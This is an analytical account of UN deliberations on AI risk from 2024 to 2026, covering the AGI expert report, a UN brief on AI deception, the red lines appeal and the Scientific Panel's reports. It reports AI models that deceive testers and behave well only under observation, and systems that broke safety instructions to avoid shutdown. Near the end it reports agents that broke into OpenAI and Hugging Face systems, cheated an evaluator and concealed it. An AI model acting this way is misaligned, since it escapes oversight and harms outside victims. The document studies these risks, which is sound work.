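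The General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI on 24 December 2024, five days after the American meeting. The Netherlands and South Korea had written it months earlier, and one of the Assembly's committees had already backed it by 165 votes to 2, so it was not a result of the meeting. Bengio's briefing came four weeks after the Assembly adopted its resolution on the scientific panel, too late to influence it.

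Cha's note described the 2025 debate as a chance to "exchange views" and mentioned no outcome document. After the American and Russian speeches, it seems unlikely that all 15 members could have agreed on a statement about loss of control.

The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement that Slovenia issued on 31 December 2025 with fellow Council members France, Denmark and Greece. The four governments acknowledged significant risks from the irresponsible use of AI, insisted that international law applies to it, and urged states to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". They took no position on how to govern AI, and the statement did not commit any other Council member. Slovenia, which had also asked for regular briefings on AI from the Secretary-General, left the Council the same day.

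## Expert reports on general AI and deception, and the red lines appeal, 2025–2026

Between May 2025 and March 2026, researchers also warned the UN in writing, through a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks), a public appeal for international "red lines", and a brief on AI systems that deceive people. Yoshua Bengio had links to all three. The report called for a General Assembly session on AGI, but no state seems to have requested one. The appeal called for governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, and by early December they had not. No government was required to reply to any of these documents.

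### A report for the Assembly's former presidents

Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project complained in 2023 that nobody at the Security Council's first AI meeting distinguished existing AI from general AI. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly soon asked him to form and chair an expert panel on general AI, according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

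This council consists of former presidents of the Assembly and, despite its name, has no part in the Assembly's decisions. They founded it in 1992 and revived it in 2022, and in April 2025 they still hoped the Assembly would make it a permanent observer, according to UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025). The declaration is an official Assembly document only because Slovakia, which hosted the meeting, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it.

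The panel had nine members, all serving in a personal capacity. Besides Glenn and Bengio, they were Stuart Russell, who had argued against autonomous weapons in Geneva; Jaan Tallinn, formerly of the Advisory Body; Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Renan Araujo of Brazil; Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea; Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria; and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica.

The former presidents agreed the panel's mandate in Seoul in 2024, and *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) quotes it at length. They asked for a report on risks and opportunities, but they also told the panel to "stress the urgency" of the subject and to focus on mobilising the Assembly. The panel was therefore following instructions when it concluded that AGI was urgent. Its reasons may still be good, but the conclusion would be more convincing if the panel had been free to conclude that AGI was not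 urgent.

The main reason was timing. The panel thought that companies and governments might build many forms of AGI before 2030, whereas international institutions take years to set up. It listed six consequences of doing nothing:

- an irreversible loss of human oversight
- easier access to weapons of mass destruction
- attacks on power grids, banks and hospitals
- extreme concentration of power
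- existential risk
- the loss of AGI's benefits

The panel suggested that large swarms of autonomous weapons controlled by AGI could form a new category of weapon of mass destruction. This adds AGI control to the argument Russell made in Geneva.

The panel was much blunter about existential risk than the Advisory Body had been in 2024. It wrote that AGI might develop goals of its own and seek power to achieve them. It cited governments, experts and AI companies as saying that such systems might then try to overpower humans. But the panel itself said that these scenarios were "not far-fetched science fiction hypotheticals" and that developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing them with high confidence.

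The panel cited deception and self-preservation in existing systems as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the former presidents, lists several models with documented deceptive strategies, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These cases support the claim that the precursors exist, but they are much weaker evidence for the claim about overpowering humans, because a model that misleads someone in a test may have neither the means to do more nor a lasting goal that would lead it to try.

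The panel wanted the Assembly to consider four proposals at a session devoted to AGI:

- a global observatory to track research and give states early warning
- an international system to certify that an AGI is secure, under control and not deceptive
- a framework convention with tiers of risk, licensing, and "red lines or tripwires" for the most dangerous development
- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency, perhaps resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency

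All four depend partly on knowing what counts as AGI. The Seoul mandate said that AGI did not exist yet. By May 2026, Glenn was dividing it into three stages and noting that some people thought the first had already arrived. Governments could easily spend years arguing over whether a treaty on AGI applied to a particular model. Risk tiers based on what a system can do would avoid some of this.

### What the Assembly did with it

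The panel published its report on 28 May 2025. According to the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel had by then formally submitted it to the president of the Assembly. The report came in time to inform the negotiations on resolution 79/325, but the text states adopted that August created no AGI observatory or certification system.

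Later that year Glenn's group held briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the Assembly's president. The request for a special session predated the report. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes a March 2025 letter that made the request and also proposed a UN convention on AI. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) records that an open letter issued through the Club of Rome, an international think tank, made the same request a year later. In May 2026 the request was still on Glenn's list headed "For Discussion", just below "More Club of Rome letters?"

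The Assembly adopted a resolution on AI that summer, at Tajikistan's initiative. The resolution makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, starting in 2027, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution*.

The report had more success in the press, partly because journalists overstated its backing. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* attributed the warning to "the United Nations". The report actually came from nine experts, who addressed it to a council of former office-holders, and no UN member state had agreed to any of it.

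### The Scientific Advisory Board on deception

Glenn's panel wanted inspectors to certify that an AGI was not deceptive. Such certification still looks some way off. *AI Deception*, a brief published by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board on 19 March 2026, warns that the tools for detecting and controlling deception "are not yet keeping pace" with the problem.

António Guterres set up the Board in 2023 to advise him on science in general, and it is separate from the Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel. The outside scientists he first named to it included Bengio, Fei-Fei Li and specialists in fields such as ecology and neuroscience. Chief scientists from UN agencies also took part. According to its publications page, the Board sets its priorities on the Secretary-General's advice and consults outside experts on each brief. Other briefs cover deep-sea mining, small nuclear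 reactors and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

The Board defines deception as misleading people or other systems about what an AI system "knows, intends, or can do", and explicitly excludes ordinary mistakes. Intelligibberish's *The UN Just Named Three Ways Your AI Is Lying to You* (2026) reports that the brief describes three kinds of deception: bluffing about abilities, behaving well only while developers are watching, and manipulating surroundings, sometimes together with other AI systems. The article illustrates bluffing with a chatbot that invents a citation, which is probably a bad example, since the Board excludes such errors.

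The Board's argument about control has several steps:

1. Training can reward deception by accident. A system that earns approval for pleasing answers, for instance, may learn to flatter users it knows are wrong. A system may also deceive because doing so helps it avoid correction or shutdown.
2. A deceptive system can mislead the people who test it and hide how it reached its answers.
3. Safety measures that rely on those tests then become less reliable.
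4. People may lose control of the system without having noticed the problem.

The Board itself concludes that deception "can result in the loss of control", but it gives no probability. The evidence is strongest for the first two steps, because the Board says researchers have already observed deception in both specialised and general-purpose models. The last step is an inference about more capable systems with greater autonomy. It does not follow from the others if developers limit what a system can access, as the Board recommends.

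Inspectors can analyse a system's text, probe it from outside or examine its internal workings, but the Board considers none of these methods sufficient alone. Better training and tighter limits on access may help, but systems may adapt. That would be a problem for any certification of honesty, because a system that behaves well only under observation would pass.

The Board recommends seven works for further reading. Bengio led two of them, the International AI Safety Report and a paper on the catastrophic risks of superintelligent agents. The brief therefore presents Bengio's view through a new institution, but it adds less independent support for that view than UN publication might suggest.

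The Board called for international cooperation, shared evaluation standards and early action. It did not ask for a particular decision, and there is no sign that negotiators have used the brief in any text. The brief appeared seven months after Resolution 79/325.

Even the Scientific Panel seems to have been reluctant to warn that deception could lead to loss of control. Glenn's slides of May 2026 include a message that he attributes to Bengio, by then the Panel's co-chair. In it, Bengio says that the Panel's members worried much more about current harms, inequality and concentrated power. He expected them to mention deception "but not the loss of control plausible consequence". He said that resistance came from members with industry ties "but also from ordinary academics".

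The message is second-hand, and Glenn had a reason to publicise it because he wanted the Panel to set up a working group on AGI. Companies have an obvious interest in keeping loss of control out of a UN report, but if the message is accurate, academics without that interest also found the claim too hypothetical, so corporate self-interest alone is a less likely explanation for the objection. The Panel did write about loss of control that September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

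### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the Assembly's high-level week and two days before Bengio briefed the Security Council. The appeal urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its lead organisers were Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society.

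More than 200 prominent people signed the appeal at its launch, and the campaign later counted more than 300, along with more than 90 organisations. Signatories include Bengio, Russell, Zeng Yi, Geoffrey Hinton, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel with Bengio. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed, as did Robert Trager, who has criticised Russell on autonomous weapons.

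The text is broad, which made it easier to assemble such a group. Someone who fears extinction and someone who mainly fears surveillance could both sign it without agreeing on much else. The campaigners mention engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment, and they warn that "meaningful human control" will become harder. The appeal itself contains none of the five terms.

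*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes an earlier call for such limits, made by Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

The organisers give examples of possible red lines but do not ask signatories to endorse any of them. Some would bar states from letting AI launch nuclear weapons or from deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and bar anyone from using AI for social scoring. Others would bar developers from building systems that can copy themselves without permission, or that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

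Some of these red lines already had support. The organisers point out that the United States and China had agreed to keep nuclear launch decisions with humans, and that all of UNESCO's members had adopted a rule against social scoring and mass surveillance. The nuclear agreement shows that rivals can sometimes agree. The UNESCO rule is less encouraging because it is part of a non-binding recommendation.

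### Vagueness, verification and enforcement

Critics objected that most of the examples lack the clear trigger a red line needs so that everyone knows when someone has crossed it. Models gradually get better at copying themselves, and an ordinary search engine "facilitates" weapons development a little. A ban on AI that replaces many workers could be presented as a red line in the same way, although many signatories would presumably oppose it. The critics worried that signatories had endorsed quite different policies.

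The organisers replied that the appeal was a first step, and that scientists and diplomats would have to define the lines together. They also argued that a threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary, like the maximum probability of disaster that regulators set for aircraft and nuclear plants. A technical body could update the AI thresholds as the science improved.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it does not fully answer the complaint about the signatures. Engineers can estimate a reactor's chance of failure from its parts and its history, but there is no accepted way to calculate the chance that a new model will escape control. Until the lines are defined, the signatures are evidence of support for limits in general, but little evidence of support for any particular limit. Segerie argued for the appeal by saying that, even if countries cannot agree on what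 they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). Prohibitions may well be easier to agree on than goals, but the hard bargaining starts when countries have to define what is prohibited.

Compliance is harder to verify for some red lines than for others. Inspectors could check a ban on AI in nuclear command by examining procedures and equipment, if states let them in. Checking a ban on a behaviour requires testing AI systems, and the Board's brief explains why a deceptive system might pass. Companies also have secrets to protect, and an earlier Board brief, published in June 2025, covers ways to verify claims about frontier AI while keeping some information confidential. Organisers of the appeal suggested that an international technical body, perhaps built on the existing network of government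 AI safety institutes, could do the checking.

The scientists' earlier statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, has the more detailed enforcement plan. It proposes that governments register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Countries would let a foreign developer into their markets only if its home country's rules met a global standard. This wouldn't require a world authority, since each government would police its own market. It would put real pressure on a small country, but much less on the United States, which has a huge market of its own and many of the leading companies.

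The World Economic Forum (2025) gave breaking into computer systems as one example of behaviour that a red line should rule out. OpenAI's agents did this in summer 2026. Governments had not agreed on what should happen in such a case, so the incident led to investigation and argument.

### The deadline

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on red lines or made them operational. The closest they have come to progress on any of the example red lines is the Geneva weapons decision of November 2026, which may not lead to binding rules.

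Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for agreed international red lines, at the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, and warned of existential risk (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification and common safety limits, which are close to the campaign's demands. The appeal may have helped make the phrase "red lines" familiar, but scientists had been using it since at least 2024, so the shared wording is weak evidence that the appeal influenced him.

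At the General Assembly that September, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Donald Trump said in the same debate that his government would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In November Guterres asked countries to develop the framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). This new deadline would fall about a year after the campaign's, and a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything. Guterres will also have left office by then. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is therefore critical for AI governance.

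### Who asked, and who had to answer

Former Assembly presidents commissioned the AGI report, and the Scientific Advisory Board chose deception as a subject on the Secretary-General's advice. No UN body asked for the red lines appeal. How blunt each document was seems to have depended mostly on how many people had to agree to it. Nine experts called existential risk a real prospect within the decade, while campaigners who wanted hundreds of signatures left the term out of their appeal.

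The three documents also came from overlapping groups, so a diplomat who received them all might mistake them for independent warnings. Bengio helped to write the AGI report, signed the appeal and was among the Board's first members. Russell and Lan Xue also worked on the report and signed the appeal. This overlap makes the documents weaker evidence of a scientific consensus than three from separate groups would be, though it does not make them wrong.

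The president of the Assembly received the AGI report for what the former presidents called "consideration and further action", but they could not require either. The Board's advice went to Guterres, who was free to ignore it. Any member state could have turned one of these requests into a draft resolution, as Tajikistan did with its international day. No state is known to have done so for a special session on AGI or for the red lines.

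## The UN Scientific Panel and its first report, July 2026

Resolution 79/325 gives the Scientific Panel a place at the Global Dialogue to present its findings, whereas the former Assembly presidents and the red lines campaigners could only ask governments for a hearing. The panel's 40 members published their first report on 1 July 2026. They wrote, as their own view, that the risk of losing control of AI agents is growing and that present oversight cannot cope with it, but they did not mention extinction. Governments discussed AI in Geneva the following week, and the meeting's chairs saw agreement on four points, which did not include loss of control.

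### A panel that may not give advice

States divided the work between the Panel, which gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies and others discuss what to do about it. While negotiating resolution 79/325, states argued about the scientists' independence. Maria Ressa told the General Assembly on 19 June that this had "proved contentious", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She said developing countries know what it means to depend on systems that they did not build and cannot inspect.

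The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, which excludes much of the catastrophic risk that speakers had already raised at the UN. It leaves out the weapon swarms Stuart Russell warned about and the danger that AI will rush two nuclear powers into war. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also set aside military chemical and biological misuse. An AI agent that escaped an army's control would presumably be excluded too, even if a bank used the same model. António Guterres told the Global Dialogue that AI "does not respect that line" between military and non-military use, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

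Reporters at the launch pressed the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Ressa, on the rule against prescribing policy. According to the United Nations transcript, an Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to check new models before release. A reporter from the news agency AFP said climate scientists had spent years explaining the problem without success, and asked whether the Panel should at least be able to warn that one direction "could be the end of humanity". Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". People who had watched the political disputes over climate reports had advised the Panel to keep the two separate.

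That is a good answer about recommendations, but it does not address the AFP reporter's last point. Whether AI could kill everybody is a question of fact, though a hard one to settle, and a panel can report what scientists think about it without telling any government what to do. The mandate therefore does not explain why the word "extinction" is missing. The members were also not especially strict about the rule elsewhere, writing that the arrival of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

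### Forty members, seven working groups

Two of the Panel's 40 members are American, although the United States voted against the Panel's membership in February 2026. China and Germany also have two members each, the most any country is allowed, and the other 34 members come from 34 different countries. All 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government.

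The members elected Bengio and Ressa co-chairs. Of the six outside experts who briefed the Security Council's AI meetings between 2023 and 2025, Bengio is the only one on the Panel. Russell and Jaan Tallinn, who worked with him on the report about general AI, are not members. Many of the other members study different problems. Sonia Livingstone of Britain writes about children's rights online, Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium about AI and authoritarianism, and Anna Korhonen of Finland about the languages that AI serves badly.

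The European Union asked in June how the Panel managed conflicts of interest, since many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa had already acknowledged the pull of governments and of a largely industry-funded field. "We felt it," she told the Assembly, according to the United Nations, and said the members had "held the line".

Bengio said the panel's members formed seven working groups, ranked the ones they wanted to join, and opened every group's drafts and meetings to everyone. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made the urgent decisions. Jerome Glenn had wanted a group devoted to general AI, but none of the seven was. The group responsible for loss of control also had to cover cyberattacks, electronic waste and data centres' water use.

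The Panel first met in March and held a three-day meeting in Madrid in April. Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. Amandeep Gill, whose office had also served the Advisory Body, coordinated the secretariat. UN staff helped with editing but answered to the members on substance.

### "No scientific guarantees"

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI begin their case about control with testing. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and, apart from some legally required disclosures, decide what officials see. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they get nearly full marks on many others. The panel adds that models can deceive the people who test them and may recognise when they are being tested. A model with both abilities could hide a dangerous skill, whether or not someone had instructed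 it to.

The same weakness matters more in AI agents because they can take actions. The members wrote that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act. They judged current oversight inadequate because it lacks robust ways to detect a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims, schemes towards its own goals, or behaves differently during a test. The members presented these as their own judgements rather than the views of worried experts, whereas the Advisory Body had said only that it could not exclude a "rogue AI".

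The members also thought control would become harder as AI does more AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones. Models had improved since those tests, so the members treated the results as a minimum. They wrote that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Their source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the figure probably describes Google rather than the whole industry. They said only that "some forecasters" expect this feedback to speed up progress.

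In the executive summary, the panel members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". That claim is modest by itself, since scientists can guarantee very little about any complicated machine. More importantly, they add in the same sentence that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. Their example is of AI systems that broke safety instructions in the laboratory to avoid being shut down. This is good evidence of disobedience but weaker evidence of loss of control, which also requires that people cannot reliably stop the system once they notice the disobedience.

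The report has 386 references, but the entry headed "Loss of control" cites none. When the members returned to the subject in their section on governance, they cited only a 2015 paper on "corrigibility", meaning a system's willingness to accept correction. One of its four authors is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI will cause human extinction. A paper that old cannot show whether anyone has solved the problem since. More recent work on deception and on models that recognise when they are being tested appears in the section on testing, so the evidence is better than the "Loss of control" entry suggests.

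### Next to children, languages and jobs

The passages directly about control would take up about one page of the roughly 40-page main text. The phrase "loss of control" appears five times, but never in the executive summary, where the members wrote instead about "retaining control" and "controllability". They did acknowledge in the summary that reliable methods for retaining control are lacking.

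The members wrote more about harms that are already happening. They described a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot had drawn him into a sexual fantasy and urged him to "come home". They reported that a British charity had assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. They also gave examples of translation errors in Tigrinya, which has at least 7 million speakers in the Horn of Africa. Translation software had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and had described antibiotics as insecticides to a patient who had received them.

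The evidence on jobs conflicted. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, but Danish researchers found almost no effect. The members also wrote at length about countries that cannot build or inspect the AI systems they use. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries have 10 per cent.

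This balance is easy to defend, because researchers can count the victims of these harms and the Panel's readers include many governments whose citizens barely have access to AI. The security section's list of "prominent" risks is harder to defend. It puts loss of control after bias, deception and sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users), with no indication that one of these could be far worse than the others.

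The members were more willing to describe an extreme outcome when economists had modelled it. They quoted forecasts of AI's economic effect ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to full automation. In the full-automation model, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply, and workers' share of income drops from around 60 per cent towards zero. They gave no such range for loss of control, so a reader cannot tell whether they had in mind limited harm or the end of civilisation.

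### Extinction and the list of gaps

The report does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It uses "superintelligence" once, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has changed, and "catastrophic" twice. The members wrote that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and their first example was misuse by novices. At the end of the section on agents, they wrote that society should not build and deploy systems with "a potential for catastrophic harm".

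The Panel says its task includes documenting disagreements among scientists, and the disagreement over extinction risk was well known. Bengio and Yann LeCun had taken opposite sides of it before the Security Council. The report could have recorded in a couple of sentences that some researchers take the risk seriously, that others reject it, and that no agreed method exists for settling the matter. The Advisory Body had said nearly as much in 2023.

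The haste may be part of the explanation, and the members did say that they had not tried to cover every risk. Some may also have thought that a question with so little data did not belong in a scientific report. Guterres had encouraged a similar attitude when he announced the members' confirmation. According to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*, he hoped that their analysis would help countries "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination".

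Near the end, the members listed seven areas in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- productivity and the wider economy
- jobs
- the use of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- energy, water and other environmental effects
- the AI supply chain
- whether existing rules work
- effects on individuals and on society as a whole

The list omits loss of control. Elsewhere in the report, the members described keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem and the risks from several agents interacting as "poorly understood", which sounds very much like a gap. They called the listed items "example areas", so they did not present the list as complete. The omission could mean that they felt sure of their conclusion, though these descriptions suggest otherwise, or perhaps nobody carried the point over in the rush. Whatever the reason,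 a research ministry that used the list to decide what to fund would miss loss of control.

The Panel's plans for shorter briefs also omitted loss of control. The members named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as subjects, and suggested others such as space and financial markets. The European Union proposed nine topics in June, including cybersecurity and malicious use but not loss of control. The members did not limit themselves to their own list, however, so they could still take up loss of control later.

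### A floor, or a middle

Ressa had warned diplomats in June that "consensus has a cost". She said that when 40 scientists from such different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards middle positions, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She therefore asked governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The image is only partly right, because seeking consensus weakens reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. A member who expected AI progress to stall might have called the same text a ceiling. Ressa also told reporters that it was "the minimum we all agree on", which overstates the agreement. According to the disclaimer at the front, the report reflects a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Its phrase "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" presumably should have read "unanimous". The report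 contains no dissenting notes, so outsiders cannot tell how many members had doubts about the passage on loss of control.

The report seems to have gone further than Bengio expected. In the message that Glenn made public in May, Bengio predicted that the Panel would mention deception but not that it might lead to loss of control. The published report connects the two, calling deception "relevant to loss-of-control scenarios". If the message is genuine, either Bengio and his allies won the argument in the last few weeks or the resistance was weaker than he had feared. The disclaimer states that the report does not represent the views of the UN or of any government, so the sentence on deception represents only the experts' view.

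### The other Bengio report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, eight times. These citations are better evidence of influence than similar wording would be. Seven are to the 2026 edition, which is listed under two reference numbers, and one is to a 2025 update.

The citations support some of the Panel's main points, including its claim that the public's assurance of safety depends largely on companies' goodwill, and its definition of alignment problems. The most important citation is for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. UN press officers put this idea at the centre of their announcement, and both co-chairs explained it to reporters. It is a strong argument when a mistake cannot be reversed. But it includes no threshold for how much evidence is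 enough, so a government could use it to justify action against almost any imagined danger.

Eight citations are few for a report with several hundred references, and other members also cited their own work. Still, the two reports are not fully independent evidence of the same danger.

The panel's members also cited an article co-authored by Nick Bostrom, who had warned the UN about superintelligence in New York in 2015. The article is about how swarms of AI accounts could fake public opinion. The members cited the Scientific Advisory Board's brief on deception once, for the remark that international coordination could reduce global risks.

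### What the co-chairs said for themselves

The co-chairs went further in the press release than the Panel had in the report. The Panel's members had written that agents might violate instructions. According to the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that as AI grows more capable, science cannot rule out that it will do catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". This explicitly includes a catastrophe that no human intended.

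Ressa, the journalist, came closest to speaking of extinction when she said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. The report does not mention a risk to the species.

At the briefing, Bengio described a chain of events that the report only touches on. Companies already use AI to write most of the code for their next models. If AI became as good as the best human researchers, it could design a better successor, which could then do the same, and millions of copies could work on the problem at once. Bengio said that some people in the companies thought this might be 18 months to two years away. He called himself "agnostic" and stressed that progress might also stall the following month. He argued that a sensible government needs policies that would work in either case, and that nobody was ready for rapid progress.

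He also said, "my role is to raise a warning here", though a few minutes earlier he had described the Panel's role as laying out facts. Ressa was more careful. She made clear that she was not speaking as co-chair before she told journalists that they might have to take the matter to the public. Few readers would notice that distinction. A few days later, Global Issues published *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The phrase "catastrophic harm" appears in both the report and Bengio's statement, but only Bengio had said that AI might cause such harm on its own.

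### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the meeting. States had designed it for discussion rather than decisions, and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes it as a platform for talking about cooperation and sharing good practice.

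The programme in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists an hour-long presentation of the Panel's findings by Bengio and Ressa on the opening morning, immediately after the ceremony. CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) called their presentation a central highlight of the day.

Guterres spoke before them and gave his own summary of the science. On 1 July Ressa had given reporters three headlines: the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed". Guterres also gave three warnings, about speed, power and truth. His third was about disinformation instead of control, though he covered part of the subject of control under speed. He said institutions built to govern machines that follow commands are "not ready for machines that decide". He added that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", and later that this might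 be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines live together, though he did not say what would happen to later generations.

His proposals were more practical. He wanted common safety standards and testing methods for frontier AI, which would help with loss of control and other dangers. His most detailed proposal was a child safety pledge, which asks companies to test any system that children can reach, prevent sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress with a real person. He also used the phrase "red lines", but he applied it to human rights and to human decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, not to systems that people cannot shut down.

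### What states took up

Governments had shown their priorities at the General Assembly on 19 June. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, and the European Union spoke for its 27 members. The two groups represent about 160 of the UN's 193 states, and neither speaker mentioned loss of control over AI. Uruguay asked about access to technology, financing and knowledge transfer, and whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", which the resolution does not allow. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, stressed each state's right to set its own AI policy.

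They had not yet seen the report, and nobody had prompted them. Bengio's opening remarks that day focused on the concentration of power and how the Panel worked, and did not mention loss of control. He told reporters on 1 July that the divide between countries had been "very, very central" in the minds of member states.

The Geneva agenda left room for the subject. Resolution 79/325 lists safe AI and "robust human oversight" among the themes, and the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* records a session of nearly three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a meeting mainly about the risks of a widening technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

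López and Tammsaar later published a summary. The abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence": AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, skills and data persist; human rights, particularly children's, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The abstract's closest references to the Panel's warning about agents are "risks" and "AI-related harms".

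The list records only shared views, so a delegation could have spoken at length about loss of control without the topic appearing there, if too few others raised it. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the chairs to include red lines against mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal AI and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. None of these more familiar demands is among the four areas either. The groups' list did not include a ban on AI that people cannot control.

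The summary is the two chairs' own account, so it would not have bound any state even if it had mentioned loss of control. States will meet for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, when the Panel is due to present its first full annual report.

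## The panel's brief on losing control of AI agents, and its critics

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel's July report had about a page on keeping AI under control. The new brief is devoted to the subject, and it mentions extinction, which the July report does not. The panel's first full annual report is due in May 2027.

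### How the subject came up

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as subjects for its briefs. It had also promised briefs on "developments as they arise", and its mandate lets it publish one whenever it sees a need, so its members did not have to ask any government before changing their plans.

The development was a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July 2026, the agents overstepped their limits and broke into some of the computer systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal this, and nobody was directing them step by step. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the Hugging Face breach to July, so the members can hardly have had it in mind when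 they published their list on 1 July.

Bengio had already made the argument in public before the brief came out. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), a Time magazine essay dated 9 September, he called the recent incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and that autonomous agents were the central threat (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026).

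The Panel probably took up loss of control because its members now had a case to examine, with a victim outside the company that ran the test, rather than because Bengio steered them towards his own subject. He may well have proposed it, but his arguments had hardly changed since May. At that time, if the message that Jerome Glenn made public is genuine, Bengio did not expect his colleagues even to connect deception with loss of control. The Panel has not explained, in its press release or on its web page for the brief, who suggested the subject or whether anyone objected.

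### The argument from the incident

The members drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. In July they had complained that companies mostly decide what outsiders learn about their models. An account based only on OpenAI's disclosures would have had that weakness. METR's investigation reduces it, though METR presumably also depended on the companies for much of its evidence.

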